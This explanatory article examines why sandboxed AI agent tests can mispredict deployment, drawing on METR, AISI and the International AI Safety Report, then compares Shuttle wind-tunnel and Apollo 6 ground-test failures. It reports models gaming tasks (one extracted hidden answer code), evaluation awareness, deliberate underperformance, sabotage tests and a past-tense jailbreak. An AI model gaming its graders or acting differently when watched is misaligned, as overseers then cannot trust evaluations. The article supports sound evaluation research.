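# When sandboxed AI evaluations fail to predict behaviour in real deployment

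## What does a sandboxed evaluation measure, and what is inferred from it?

An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Before a new model is released, its developer and sometimes outside evaluators run it as an agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment where it can act without affecting real systems. They count how often the agent completes a task or does something it should not. They use that count to infer how the model will act in deployment, on real tasks for the public or inside the company that built it. This extrapolation can be wrong even when the evaluators run the test correctly, because a sandbox differs from the real world in ways that change what an agent does and what it can achieve.

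### One test from start to finish

The nonprofit evaluator METR has run one such test on many leading models, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the full procedure. The test uses over a hundred self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check. To measure difficulty, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent, and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts.

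METR then connects the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits. It adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks to remove failures caused by the set-up. Evaluators use the term elicitation for this effort to draw out a model's best performance. For the runs that count towards the result, METR uses a separate, larger set of tasks and runs the model six independent times on each, for about a thousand runs in all.

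In each run, the agent receives its instructions and calls a tool. The sandbox returns output or an error message, which the agent uses to choose its next step. This repeats until the agent submits its work or reaches a limit on time or on tokens, the units of text that a model processes. A grader then marks the submission. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual graders: a match against a stored answer, unit tests that check whether code works, or other language models acting as judges. At METR, software and staff also look for runs where the agent exploited a loophole, and people rescore those runs if necessary. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, in which the probability of success falls as the time a human needs for the task rises. The model's "50% time horizon" is the task time at which the curve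 crosses 50%.

When METR (2026) ran this test on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the score depended on how METR counted cheating. The model cheated often, in one task by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The horizon was 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) when METR counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

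### Capability and propensity

The time-horizon test is a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do when it tries. A capability evaluation is called a dangerous-capability evaluation if the ability it tests could cause grave harm, and the result helps determine which safeguards the model needs. For instance, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats Sol and two smaller models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement, and OpenAI adapts its safeguards to that profile.

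A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had four models play a research assistant inside an AI laboratory to test whether they would sabotage safety research. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports initial evidence against such a tendency in a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A laboratory could use a result like this to decide whether to let the model work on safety research, and how closely to supervise it.

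Tests of ability and tests of inclination can't replace each other, because a model may be able to do harm without being inclined to, or the reverse. An evaluator should push a model as hard as possible when measuring its ability, but has to avoid pressuring it when measuring its inclinations, because pressure creates the behaviour under study. METR (2026) kept the two separate in its review of Claude Opus 5.5, using five tasks to test abilities relevant to AI research and making no attempt to assess the model's alignment.

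### From the rate in the test to the rate in deployment

Let *T* be the rate of some behaviour under test conditions, such as the share of runs in which an agent completes a cyberattack or sabotages an experiment, and let *D* be the rate of the same behaviour in deployment. An evaluator who observes the behaviour in *k* of *n* runs can estimate *T* as *k*/*n*, but the decision the evaluation informs depends on *D*. To infer *D* from *T*, the evaluator must assume that the two are close or have grounds for a bound on the extrapolation gap, *D* − *T*.

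More runs do not shrink this gap. Three successes in 10 runs give a 95% confidence interval for *T* of about 7% to 65%, and 300 in 1,000 narrow it to about 27% to 33%. Both intervals describe only the sandbox, and *D* can still lie far outside them because of the inputs, the surroundings that respond to the agent, the system tested, or the grading.

A success rate is an average over tasks, so it changes with the mix of tasks even if the agent performs the same on each one. METR put GPT-5's time horizon at around 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. If it solves the inconsistent tasks half the time, its overall success rate is 50%. If two thirds of a firm's tasks were the kind GPT-5 always fails, and the rest were split evenly between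 the other two kinds, the rate would be 25%.

People supply inputs too, and they may be less cooperative than the ones in the test. In the τ-Bench Airline benchmark, an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers under a written policy. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 of its tasks in which the customer presses for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same on the whole benchmark, but on these tasks GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

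An agent's **surroundings** include the computers, users, defenders and other agents that react to what it does. AISI tests hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated networks for the agent to attack. It acknowledges that its ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and do not penalise actions that would set off an alarm. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on one range, AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had gained access to the network. A result that depends on the presence or absence of such a feature in the test environment is a sandbox artefact.

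Using simulated people in place of real ones can distort an evaluation's scores. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues, who compared language models playing shop customers with real customers in four countries. It reports that the tested agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on the simulator. The simulations understated performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones, so no single correction would fix the scores. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that testing one agent at a time may also miss failures that arise only among many interacting agents. Finally, a model can sometimes tell from its surroundings that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and may then act differently.

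**The system tested.** Evaluators often test a model that differs slightly from the one people will use. METR (2026) assessed an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2, and its published observations date from September 23, some weeks before the summary appeared in November. Safeguards may also differ. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR both the final version and one it called "railfree". Scores also depend on elicitation. Kirgis and colleagues cite researchers who raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages, and an analysis in which better scaffolds raised scores on a coding benchmark by as much as 20%. After release, thousands of users will be looking for similar improvements.

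A score records what the grader accepted, which may differ from what a user would accept or what a safety team needs to know. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 τ-Bench Airline tasks: nine had answer keys that conflicted with the stated policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When they removed those tasks, the share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts, averaged across 13 agents, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some of that rise is due to the method, because the search for faults began with tasks that almost every agent failed. But a team at Amazon also checked the benchmark and reached the same verdict on 41 of the 50 tasks, so the findings don't rest on one group's judgement alone.

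Graders can also be too generous. Kirgis and colleagues cite a METR study in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed SWE-Bench, a test of bug fixing. In customer service, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that a widely used evaluator can miss a serious type of failure. Statistical errors after grading can also distort results. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

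### Why failure is weaker evidence than success

In the examples above, loopholes, lenient graders and absent defenders push a capability score above what the agent would achieve in deployment, while missing tools, faulty tasks and short budgets push it below. A single test usually has several of these problems, and an evaluator cannot assume that they cancel out.

A success on a single attempt is stronger evidence about capability than a failure. An agent that completes a task without cheating can do that task under those conditions, but an agent may fail a task it is able to do because the scaffold was poor, the budget was too small, or the model refused, deliberately underperformed or had bad luck. Even ten failures in ten attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 26%, and an attacker can try more than ten times.

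Models' early failures on AISI's cyber ranges did not reflect a lasting limit on their abilities. One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to an AISI statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. The model could use up to 100 million tokens on each range, and AISI found that its performance was still improving at that limit. No model had yet solved a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. When AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview about a month later, it solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance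 rapidly in new AISI tests*.

A single act of sabotage in a propensity test also proves that a model can behave that way, but finding none proves little about rare acts. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of finding nothing, yet a million tasks in deployment would produce about 100 incidents.

### Internal and external validity

Social scientists have long distinguished between the internal and external validity of a measurement, and Kirgis and colleagues apply the distinction to agents. Internal validity is the degree to which agents with high scores have the ability being tested and agents with low scores lack it, so a faulty answer key reduces it. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the test. A simulated customer who never argues reduces external validity, even if every answer key is correct.

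Whether a problem lies in the measurement or in what is inferred from it depends on the evaluator's claim. Suppose a token limit stops an agent halfway through a cyberattack. If the evaluator claims to measure the model's general ability to attack, the limit makes the measurement itself invalid, which is an internal problem. If the claim covers only this model with this scaffold and this token budget, the measurement is sound, and the remaining question is whether real attackers will use a larger budget. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends the narrower reading for trials of AI with human participants, because a single study is informative about one configuration and not about the effects of AI in general.

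Evidence on the most serious risks does poorly by this standard. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three authors scored each study independently and settled differences by majority vote. No study achieved high external validity. Uuk and colleagues argue that responsible research practice may rule out realistic tests of the most dangerous properties. For example, it would be irresponsible to release a model onto the open internet to find out whether it can copy itself there. The ratings are judgements and cover systems available up to mid-2025, but this explanation applies to later systems too.

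### The evaluation gap in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that performance in pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk, and treats this as a central problem (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Over 100 experts produced the scientific review, with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations.

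They trace the gap to three limitations. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to. Multiple-choice questions, for example, let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to behaviour in use. Finally, testers cannot foresee every way a system might fail. Researchers have, for instance, got past safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

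Bengio and colleagues cite two studies on behaviour in use. In one, researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed similar. The other study covered more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, where models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

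The study of warm models is less direct evidence than the medical study, because its researchers found the errors by testing, and a better test before release might have found them too. The medical study draws on real use, but finding unsafe answers does not show how far their rate exceeded what the benchmarks implied. Both studies concern models that answer questions. An agent acts over many steps, so there are more points at which test and deployment can differ.

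Bengio and colleagues report that automated tests of agents in controlled environments often overestimate practical usefulness. In one study, an agent wrote working code that still needed considerable human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before anyone could use it in a real project. They also warn that tests can underestimate dangerous capabilities, because performance depends so heavily on the prompt and examples that evaluators can hardly prove a system incapable of a harmful task. Companies and governments still base high-stakes release decisions partly on such evaluations, and Bengio and colleagues know of no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

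## Why have ground tests mispredicted flight?

Engineers have compared ground tests with flight for much longer than anyone has tested AI agents, and they can often trace a failed prediction to a physical cause. Two American cases show different ways a careful test can mislead. When the Space Shuttle first returned from orbit in 1981, its nose tended to pitch up more than engineers had predicted from wind-tunnel data. On the unmanned Apollo 6 mission in 1968, two rocket engines of a heavily tested design failed because of a part that had survived ground tests.

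### What a wind tunnel has to match

In a wind tunnel, engineers hold a small model still and blow gas past it. The measurements apply to the full-size vehicle only if the flow around the model is a scaled copy of the flow in flight. Engineers check this by comparing similarity parameters, dimensionless numbers that must have the same value in the tunnel and in flight. Three of them matter for the Shuttle.

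The **Mach number** is *M* = *V*/*a*, where *V* is the flow's speed and *a* is the speed of sound in it. This number governs the shock waves that form ahead of a fast vehicle. Engineers usually call flow above about Mach 5 hypersonic.

The **Reynolds number** is *Re* = *ρVL*/*μ*, where *ρ* is the gas's density, *V* the flow speed, *L* the vehicle's length and *μ* the gas's viscosity. It measures the momentum of the flow relative to the friction inside it. It governs the boundary layer, which is the slow-moving gas next to the surface, and where that layer separates from the surface.

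The **specific heat ratio**, *γ*, is the heat needed to warm a gas by one degree at constant pressure, divided by the heat needed at constant volume. It determines how much pressure a gas's thermal energy produces: *p* = (*γ* − 1)*ρe*, where *ρ* is the density and *e* is the thermal energy per kilogram. Helium atoms store this energy only by moving about, which gives a *γ* of 1.667. The molecules in cool air also rotate, which lowers *γ* to 1.4. In very hot air they also vibrate and break apart, which absorbs energy without adding to the pressure, so *γ* falls further.

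No tunnel can match all the conditions of hypersonic flight at once. *Experimental and Computational Analysis of Shuttle Orbiter Hypersonic Trim Anomaly* (Brauckmann, Paulson and Weilmuenster, 1995) reports tests on steel models of the Orbiter, the winged part of the Shuttle. The larger models were 9.7 inches long, against 1,290 inches for the real vehicle, so *L* was 133 times smaller. If a tunnel blew air at the speed and temperature of flight, the airspeed (*V*), speed of sound (*a*) and viscosity (*μ*) would all match. The Mach number would then be right, but the Reynolds number would be 133 times too low unless the air was also 133 times as dense. The highest Reynolds number in the tests was 5.9 million at Mach 6, against 16.7 million in flight, and 1.8 million at Mach 10, against 6.2 million in flight.

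Higher up, the air is so thin that the Reynolds number in flight drops to a value a tunnel can reach, but a conventional tunnel can't match the energy of the flow. At Mach 24 the Orbiter travels at about 7 kilometres per second, and each kilogram of air it meets hits it with about 24 million joules of kinetic energy. A conventional tunnel reaches a high Mach number largely by lowering the speed of sound. The Mach 10 tunnel at NASA's Langley Research Center heats air to about 1,000 kelvin and expands it through a nozzle. This divides the temperature by 1 + 0.2*M*², which is 21 at Mach 10, and leaves the air at about 48 kelvin. Sound travels at about 140 metres per second in air that cold, so the stream reaches Mach 10 at only 1.4 kilometres per second. It carries about one million joules per kilogram, far too little to break up air molecules when the model stops the flow.

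Even a tunnel with flight speed and 133 times the density would not reproduce flight exactly. Molecules split when two particles collide, but atoms need a three-particle collision to recombine. If density rises and length falls by the same factor, molecules split at the right rate relative to the flow, but atoms recombine 133 times too fast. Engineers therefore have to choose which conditions to match based on what they think will most affect the result.

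### The Shuttle's first entry

The Orbiter enters the atmosphere belly first, with its nose raised about 40 degrees from the oncoming air. It holds a steady angle only if the force of the air on the underside ahead of its centre of gravity balances the force behind. A hinged panel at the tail, called the body flap, helps adjust this balance. Lowering it into the airflow pushes the tail up and the nose down.

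Before the first flight, engineers compiled wind-tunnel results in a design data book. To apply these results to flight, an advisory group used the Reynolds number as the main scaling parameter below Mach 15. Above Mach 15 it used a "viscous-interaction parameter", which rises with the Mach number and falls with the square root of the Reynolds number. Neither parameter accounts for the effect of hot air on *γ*. The engineers had considered that effect, but their data on it were uncertain, so they widened the design's tolerances instead of changing the prediction.

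The pitching-moment coefficient describes how strongly the air turns a vehicle nose-up or nose-down. It is the moment divided by the dynamic pressure, the wing area and the wing's average front-to-back length. In the high, fast part of the first entry, this coefficient was about 0.03 more nose-up than the data book predicted. The body flap had to deflect twice as far as expected to hold the vehicle steady, and was at about 16 degrees at Mach 23.7.

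Researchers later proposed several causes. The Mach number might have changed the pressures. In the thin air at high altitude, a thick boundary layer might have covered the flap and made it less effective, or friction around the nose might have tipped the vehicle up. The third possible cause was hot air. To distinguish among them, Brauckmann and colleagues tested models in five hypersonic tunnels and ran computer simulations of the flow under both tunnel and flight conditions. The simulations modelled the chemistry of seven kinds of particle in the heated air, including free oxygen and nitrogen atoms.

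In the simulation, air ahead of the Orbiter has a *γ* of 1.4. The air heats up sharply as it crosses the shock wave in front of the vehicle, and *γ* drops to 1.3. Closer to the surface, where more of the molecules have broken apart, *γ* is about 1.14, and around the nose it is about 1.12. By the formula above, the pressure of cool air equals 40% of the thermal energy in each unit of volume, and that share falls to 14% when *γ* is 1.14. The pressure on the belly does not fall in the same proportion, because the shock also compresses this gas more.

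The difference shows mainly at the back of the Orbiter. About 80% of the way along the body, the underside begins to curve away from the flow, and the air expands. With a lower *γ* it expands further, so its pressure drops more. This happens where the Orbiter is widest, so the lower pressure acts on a large area. Pressure under the tail helps to hold the nose down, so the nose rises when that pressure drops.

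Brauckmann and colleagues also simulated Mach 24 with *γ* held at 1.4, and the pressures along the belly differed only slightly from those at Mach 10 in a tunnel. Most of the pressure drop at the tail appeared only when they included the chemistry of hot air, so the Mach number is a poor explanation for it.

A European and American team, Muylaert, Walpot and colleagues, later put figures on this division in *Extrapolation from Wind Tunnel to Flight*. They calculated the change in pitching moment between a cold Mach 10 tunnel and a point at Mach 24.3 on the Shuttle's second flight, with the flap undeflected. The higher Mach number accounted for 0.0045 of the change and the behaviour of hot air for 0.0332, or almost nine tenths. They found that the change was very local and that lift and drag hardly changed, so checking only lift and drag would have suggested that the tunnel had predicted flight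 well.

### The tunnels that worked and the one that seemed closest to flight

The same conventional tunnels predicted flight well at lower speeds. Brauckmann and colleagues compared their results at Mach 6 and Mach 10 with the data book and the first flight. The force pressing on the underside agreed closely, but the pitching moment agreed less well, especially at Mach 10, where the gap was equivalent to moving the centre of pressure by 7.7 inches, or 0.6% of the body's length. They concluded that engineers can use such tunnels to describe this class of vehicle accurately at these speeds, provided the boundary layer is in the right state when they measure the flap's effect.

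This good record was little guide to what would happen at higher speeds. According to Muylaert and colleagues, the pitch-up in the flight data appeared at about Mach 10 and levelled off at about Mach 16. The effects of hot air matter as soon as its molecules begin to vibrate, which for oxygen happens at around 2,000 kelvin. Below that temperature, a cold tunnel leaves out nothing important. An engineer who judged the tunnels by their accuracy at Mach 6 would have had good reason to trust them, but could not have told from those results at what speed to stop.

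Two unusual tunnels at Langley provided the clearest evidence about the cause. The first used helium, which needs no heating because it stays gaseous when it expands to a high Mach number. This tunnel closely matched the Mach and Reynolds numbers of flight. The second used carbon tetrafluoride (CF4), a heavy gas with a low *γ*, at only Mach 6. The table compares both tunnels with flight and the conventional Mach 10 tunnel, using figures from Brauckmann and colleagues.

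| | Mach number | Reynolds number (millions) | *γ* near the model or vehicle | Pitching moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed flight | about 24 | about 0.8 | 1.12 to 1.14 | about 0.03 more nose-up than predicted |
| Air tunnel | 10 | 0.4 to 1.8 | 1.4 | no pitch-up of that size |
| Helium tunnel | about 20 | close to flight | 1.667 | much more nose-down than flight |
| Heavy-gas tunnel | 6 | 0.2 | about 1.15 | 0.027 to 0.029 more nose-up than in air |

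The helium tunnel matched flight best on Mach and Reynolds numbers, but its results were far too nose-down. Brauckmann and colleagues attribute this to the third number, *γ*, which is higher in helium than in cool air, whereas in flight it is lower than in cool air. By that explanation, switching from air to helium made the prediction less accurate despite the closer match on the other two numbers.

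The heavy-gas tunnel matched the flight Mach number poorly, and its Reynolds number was too low. But Brauckmann and colleagues isolated the effect of the gas by comparing heavy gas with air at the same Mach and Reynolds numbers. The pitching moment was higher in heavy gas than in air by 0.029 with the flap undeflected and by 0.027 with the flap at 16.3 degrees, both close to the discrepancy in flight. The uncertainty of each measurement was below 0.006. This does not make heavy gas a general substitute for hot air, because the size of the effect depends on the vehicle's shape, particularly on the expansion near the Orbiter's tail.

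Heavy gas imitates only one consequence of heating. Muylaert and colleagues also used facilities that heat real air very strongly for a very short time. F4, in France, reached about half the energy per kilogram of flight, and it too produced a pitch-up compared with a cold Mach 10 tunnel. HEG, a shock tube in Germany, reached about 85% of the energy of flight, but the calculated pitch-up for its conditions was smaller than for F4, which Muylaert and colleagues found somewhat surprising. They suggest that *γ* does not fall steadily as energy rises, and they asked for more analysis. Moving one condition closer to flight therefore did not guarantee a closer result. Tests in these facilities are also so short that the model's surface stays at room temperature, while the Orbiter's surface glows with heat.

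### What the flap did remains unsettled

The explanation accounts for the pressure on the body better than for the behaviour of the flap. In the computer simulation, the change from tunnel to flight was 0.040 with the flap undeflected and 0.028 with it deflected 16.3 degrees, so the deflected flap pushed the nose down harder in simulated flight than in a simulated tunnel. Brauckmann and colleagues attribute this to a smaller region of separated flow in front of the flap and a greater pressure rise on the flap itself.

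The heavy-gas tests gave nearly the same change with and without the flap deflected, which implies that the flap worked about as well as in air. Shuttle flight data also disagreed with the simulation. On early flights, engineers measured the response to short pulses of the flap and the elevons, the control surfaces on the wings, and analysts concluded from these that the data book had predicted the flap's effectiveness correctly. Brauckmann and colleagues left the disagreement unresolved. Muylaert and colleagues later calculated that hot air makes the flap about 22% more effective, which supports the earlier simulation, but their method represented the boundary layer only approximately.

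The position of the flap in steady flight shows only that the total moment was zero. That could result from a body moment of 0.03 with a flap of the predicted strength, or from a larger body moment with a stronger flap. In the second case, the data book contained two errors that partly cancelled. They would do no harm on the flights that revealed them, but they could make a prediction wrong for a different flap angle.

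### Apollo 6

The J-2 engine burned liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen. The Saturn V Moon rocket had five on its second stage and one on its third, which had to fire once to reach orbit and again to leave for the Moon. Rocketdyne built the engine and tested it on a scale that few programmes could afford. Coffman managed the J-2's development and flight support. In *Remembering the Giants*, a collection of recollections by NASA-era engine developers, he reports 38 development engines, 1,700 tests by the end of qualification and more than 3,000 by the end of the programme.

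Apollo 6, the second flight of the Saturn V, lifted off on April 4, 1968. Marshall Space Flight Center's *Saturn V Launch Vehicle Flight Evaluation Report* (1968) describes what happened on the second stage. The engines received their start command about 150 seconds after liftoff. At about 225 seconds, the area around engine 2 began to cool, a sign of leaking hydrogen. Its thrust suddenly dropped by 7,600 pounds at 319 seconds, and it shut down at 413 seconds. Engine 3 stopped about a second later, although nothing was wrong with it. Someone had swapped the wires that controlled the two engines' oxygen valves, so when engine 2 shut down, engine 3's valve closed. Technicians had checked the valves before launch, but they operated them all at once, so the check could not reveal the swapped wires.

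The third stage reached orbit, but its engine failed to restart about three hours after launch. Rocketdyne's *J-2 Engine AS-502 (Apollo 6) Flight Report* (1968) traces the cause to the first burn. The engine had passed seven ground tests, with about 700 seconds of operation. In flight it started 577 seconds after launch, and chilling from a hydrogen leak appeared at 645 seconds. The leak grew from 684 seconds, and combustion chamber pressure fell in two steps. On both stages, the first sign of a leak came about 70 seconds after the engine started.

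The leak was in a narrow fuel line that fed the engine's igniter, a small burner that keeps running while the engine fires. The original line had sections of flexible hose with a bellows, a thin corrugated tube that can stretch and bend, because the designers expected parts of the engine to expand and contract with temperature. Rocketdyne concluded that the bellows on the third-stage engine had probably cracked from fatigue. The loss of hydrogen left the igniter with too much oxygen for its fuel, and it became extremely hot. On the second stage, the heat eroded the engine until its high-pressure oxygen system opened. On the third, the igniter burned out, so the engine could not restart.

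### Finding the cause on the ground

Rocketdyne then reproduced the damage on a test stand. Engineers ran a similar engine normally for 65 seconds, introduced a small fuel leak, enlarged it to a complete break, and let hot gas flow back through the igniter for 29 seconds. The igniter burned out, and the loss of performance matched the part of the flight loss that Rocketdyne had attributed to igniter failure. The test showed what a broken line would do but not why the line had broken, because the engineers had made the leak themselves with special equipment.

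One suspected cause was pogo, a strong lengthwise shaking of the rocket's first stage. Rocketdyne shook another J-2 on a vibration table at least as hard as instruments had recorded in flight, and the engine suffered no relevant damage. The company listed the conditions this test left out, including the low air pressure at altitude, which turned out to be important.

Air liquefies at about −194 °C, so it can condense on the outside of a bare test-stand line carrying liquid hydrogen at about −253 °C. According to Coffman, analysis indicated that the bellows could fail from its own oscillations, which liquid air had probably damped on the ground. Engineers tested similar bellows with inert fluids and with liquid hydrogen, and the bellows failed. *Chariots for Apollo*, NASA's history of the lunar spacecraft, also describes vacuum tests in which the bellows vibrated violently and failed as soon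 as the fuel flow peaked. According to the book, tests at the Arnold Engineering Development Center in Tennessee also showed that frost on the lines had given extra protection against burning through when engines fired at ground conditions, but no frost formed in space.

The Arnold Center had an altitude chamber large enough to hold a J-2 attached to a full-size third stage. Pumps and a steam ejector lowered the pressure before each firing. *Altitude Developmental Testing of the J-2 Rocket Engine* (Dougherty and Rafferty, 1969) describes 14 firings there between April 30 and June 5, 1968, at pressures equivalent to altitudes of 88,000 to 109,000 feet. The first five used an interim igniter line that Rocketdyne had designed before Apollo 6 flew. It kept one flexible section but gave it a triple bellows and a double braid. The other nine used the final design, a solid steel line with no bellows.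 *Moonport*, NASA's history of the Apollo launch facilities, also records that the redesign eliminated the bellows. Strain gauges measured how much the igniter lines flexed, and the igniter worked satisfactorily in every firing. The next Saturn V launched with a crew eight months after the failure.

The altitude firings alone would be modest evidence for the new line. The nine firings of the final design averaged 14 seconds each and totalled 125 seconds, whereas the old lines had lasted more than a minute in flight. The case for the redesign was stronger because the redesign also removed the part that had failed.

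Short firings may also explain why the chamber had not exposed the problem earlier. Engineers had fired J-2 engines in it since July 1966. By June 1968 one engine had completed 115 firings there, totalling 1,483 seconds, or about 13 seconds each. Coffman says the altitude work was mainly meant to solve problems with starting the engine, and a short firing is enough for that. The chamber was also not a true vacuum, because air leaked in and operators purged it with nitrogen. A picture in Dougherty and Rafferty from the last set of firings shows frost on the igniter fuel line. The programme had therefore tested the engine for long periods only in air, and the line failed after a long period at low pressure.

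### An unmatched condition and an unnoticed protection

The Shuttle prediction was wrong because of an **unmatched condition**. The engineers knew that the tunnels lacked the hot air of high-speed flight. They could identify the quantity that the tunnels didn't match, *γ*, and estimate its value, but before the flight they could not say with confidence how much the mismatch would matter. This kind of error can go in either direction, depending on whether the value in the test is above or below the value in flight.

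The Apollo 6 engines failed because they lacked a **protection supplied by the facility**. Most of the ground tests also didn't match the low air pressure of space. Everyone involved knew about that difference, but they didn't realize that ordinary air was helping to hold the engine together. No drawing of the engine showed a layer of liquid air, so nobody had a reason to ask what would happen without it. This kind of error makes an engine look safer in the test than it is in flight, and successful runs conceal it. The seven ground tests of the third-stage engine added to the evidence that it would work on the ground, but they could not show that it would work in space. Similarly, more runs in a sandbox make the estimate of *T* more precise without shrinking the gap between *T* and *D*.

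A test facility can also add a hazard. The J-2's nozzle was designed for high altitude, and when engineers started the engine at sea level, the flow inside the nozzle pushed it sideways with a force of more than 100,000 pounds, according to Coffman. This bent the nozzle and stretched the holes where it was attached. The engineers fitted restraining arms for ground tests, so the stand now protected the engine too. They had added this protection deliberately, however, so they knew to release the arms during a firing when they needed to show that the engine could swivel.

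In both investigations, the most informative tests changed the suspected condition and kept as much else as possible the same. The heavy-gas runs isolated the effect of *γ* because their Mach and Reynolds numbers matched those of the runs in air. The vacuum tests removed the air around a bellows that had survived tests in air. Neither set of tests reproduced a whole flight, and the vacuum tests did not need a whole engine. But the investigators designed both sets after a flight had indicated which condition to examine.

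## How do engineers rely on incomplete tests, and what carries over to AI?

The Space Shuttle carried a crew on its first trip to orbit, although no ground test had reproduced its return to Earth. Aircraft designers normally start with slow, gentle flights and work up to harder ones. The Shuttle could not, because once launched it had to go through ascent, re-entry and landing. Its engineers had to decide beforehand how wrong their predictions might be and make sure the vehicle could survive errors of that size.

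### Dividing the flight among facilities

No wind tunnel covered every speed the Space Shuttle would reach between orbit and landing, so its engineers used many. Young, Underwood and colleagues report in *The Aerodynamic Challenges of the Design and Development of the Space Shuttle* that the engineers had run about 46,000 hours of tunnel tests on 101 models by the first orbital flight in 1981. The engineers also split single effects into parts and studied the parts separately. At high altitude the Orbiter steered with small thrusters, whose exhaust affected the vehicle through its thrust, by striking the surface, and by disturbing the air flowing past. The engineers measured the disturbance in wind tunnels and estimated the effect of exhaust on the surface from vacuum-chamber tests and theory.

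Combining such results requires a model of the mechanism. Most wind-tunnel models are rigid, for example, but the real Orbiter bends. A computer model of the structure predicted that the tail fin would twist under load and the rudder would lose 40% of its effectiveness. The engineers did not want to base such a large correction on theory alone, so they built a fin with correctly scaled stiffness and tested it. They then calculated and removed the effect of the mount holding the model in the tunnel.

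Gaps between test points can also hide a problem. In January 1980, researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center found that the Orbiter's stability at Mach 6 differed greatly from the values in the design data book when air met it slightly from the side. In some cases the forces grew in proportion to this sideways angle only up to half a degree, but the smallest angle in earlier tests was one degree. Simulations showed that the Orbiter could lose control while rolling from one banked turn into another. NASA changed the path of the first flight to avoid that manoeuvre near Mach 6.

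### Setting the Shuttle's tolerances

A tolerance is the error in a prediction that a design has to survive. The Shuttle's engineers set a narrow one and a wide one for each main aerodynamic quantity. (They called only the narrow ones "tolerances" and called the wide ones "variations".)

The narrow tolerance was the smallest error engineers could reasonably expect. To find it, they tested the same model in several tunnels and different models in the same tunnel, sometimes with different organisations running the tests. In one set of comparisons, the pitching-moment coefficient varied by about 0.006 between the lowest and highest results. The wide tolerance was the largest error they thought might occur on the first flight. They could not estimate it from repeat tests, because tunnels that agree with one another may all differ from flight.

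NASA therefore turned to earlier aircraft. *Correlation of Predicted and Flight Derived Stability and Control Derivatives* (Weil and Powers, 1981) compared predictions with flight results for the XB-70 experimental bomber, the X-15 rocket plane, Concorde and several others. None had the Orbiter's combination of a thick delta wing and a large, blunt body, and most of the data came from below Mach 3. Few earlier flight programmes had made checking their predictions a major aim. Weil and Powers drew the limits by engineering judgement. Some Concorde results fell outside one of them, which Weil and Powers attributed partly to a coarse graph and partly to a large correction for bending.

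The basis for the wide tolerance on pitching moment changed with the part of the flight, as Young and colleagues describe:

| Part of the flight | Basis for the wide tolerance |
|---|---|
| Below about Mach 3 | Past differences between prediction and flight |
| Faster, where air still behaves much as it does in a tunnel | The narrow tolerance multiplied by a safety factor, usually 1.5 |
| The high, fast part of entry | The narrow tolerance, plus a calculated allowance for hot air on the nose-up side only |

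The allowance for hot air came from a 1974 theoretical study, which predicted that hot air would push the Orbiter's nose up. The computer programs of the time could not represent the Orbiter's shape well enough for engineers to trust the size of the effect, so the engineers used what they considered a conservative estimate, and only to widen the tolerance.

The engineers then tested the design against these errors. Gamble, Cooke and colleagues report in *The Development and Application of Aerodynamic Uncertainties* that pilots flew almost 600 simulated entries, using 26 combinations of errors in the Orbiter's sideways stability and control. The simulations led to several changes. With one combination, firing a single sideways thruster could reverse the pilot's control, so the engineers made the system always fire at least two.

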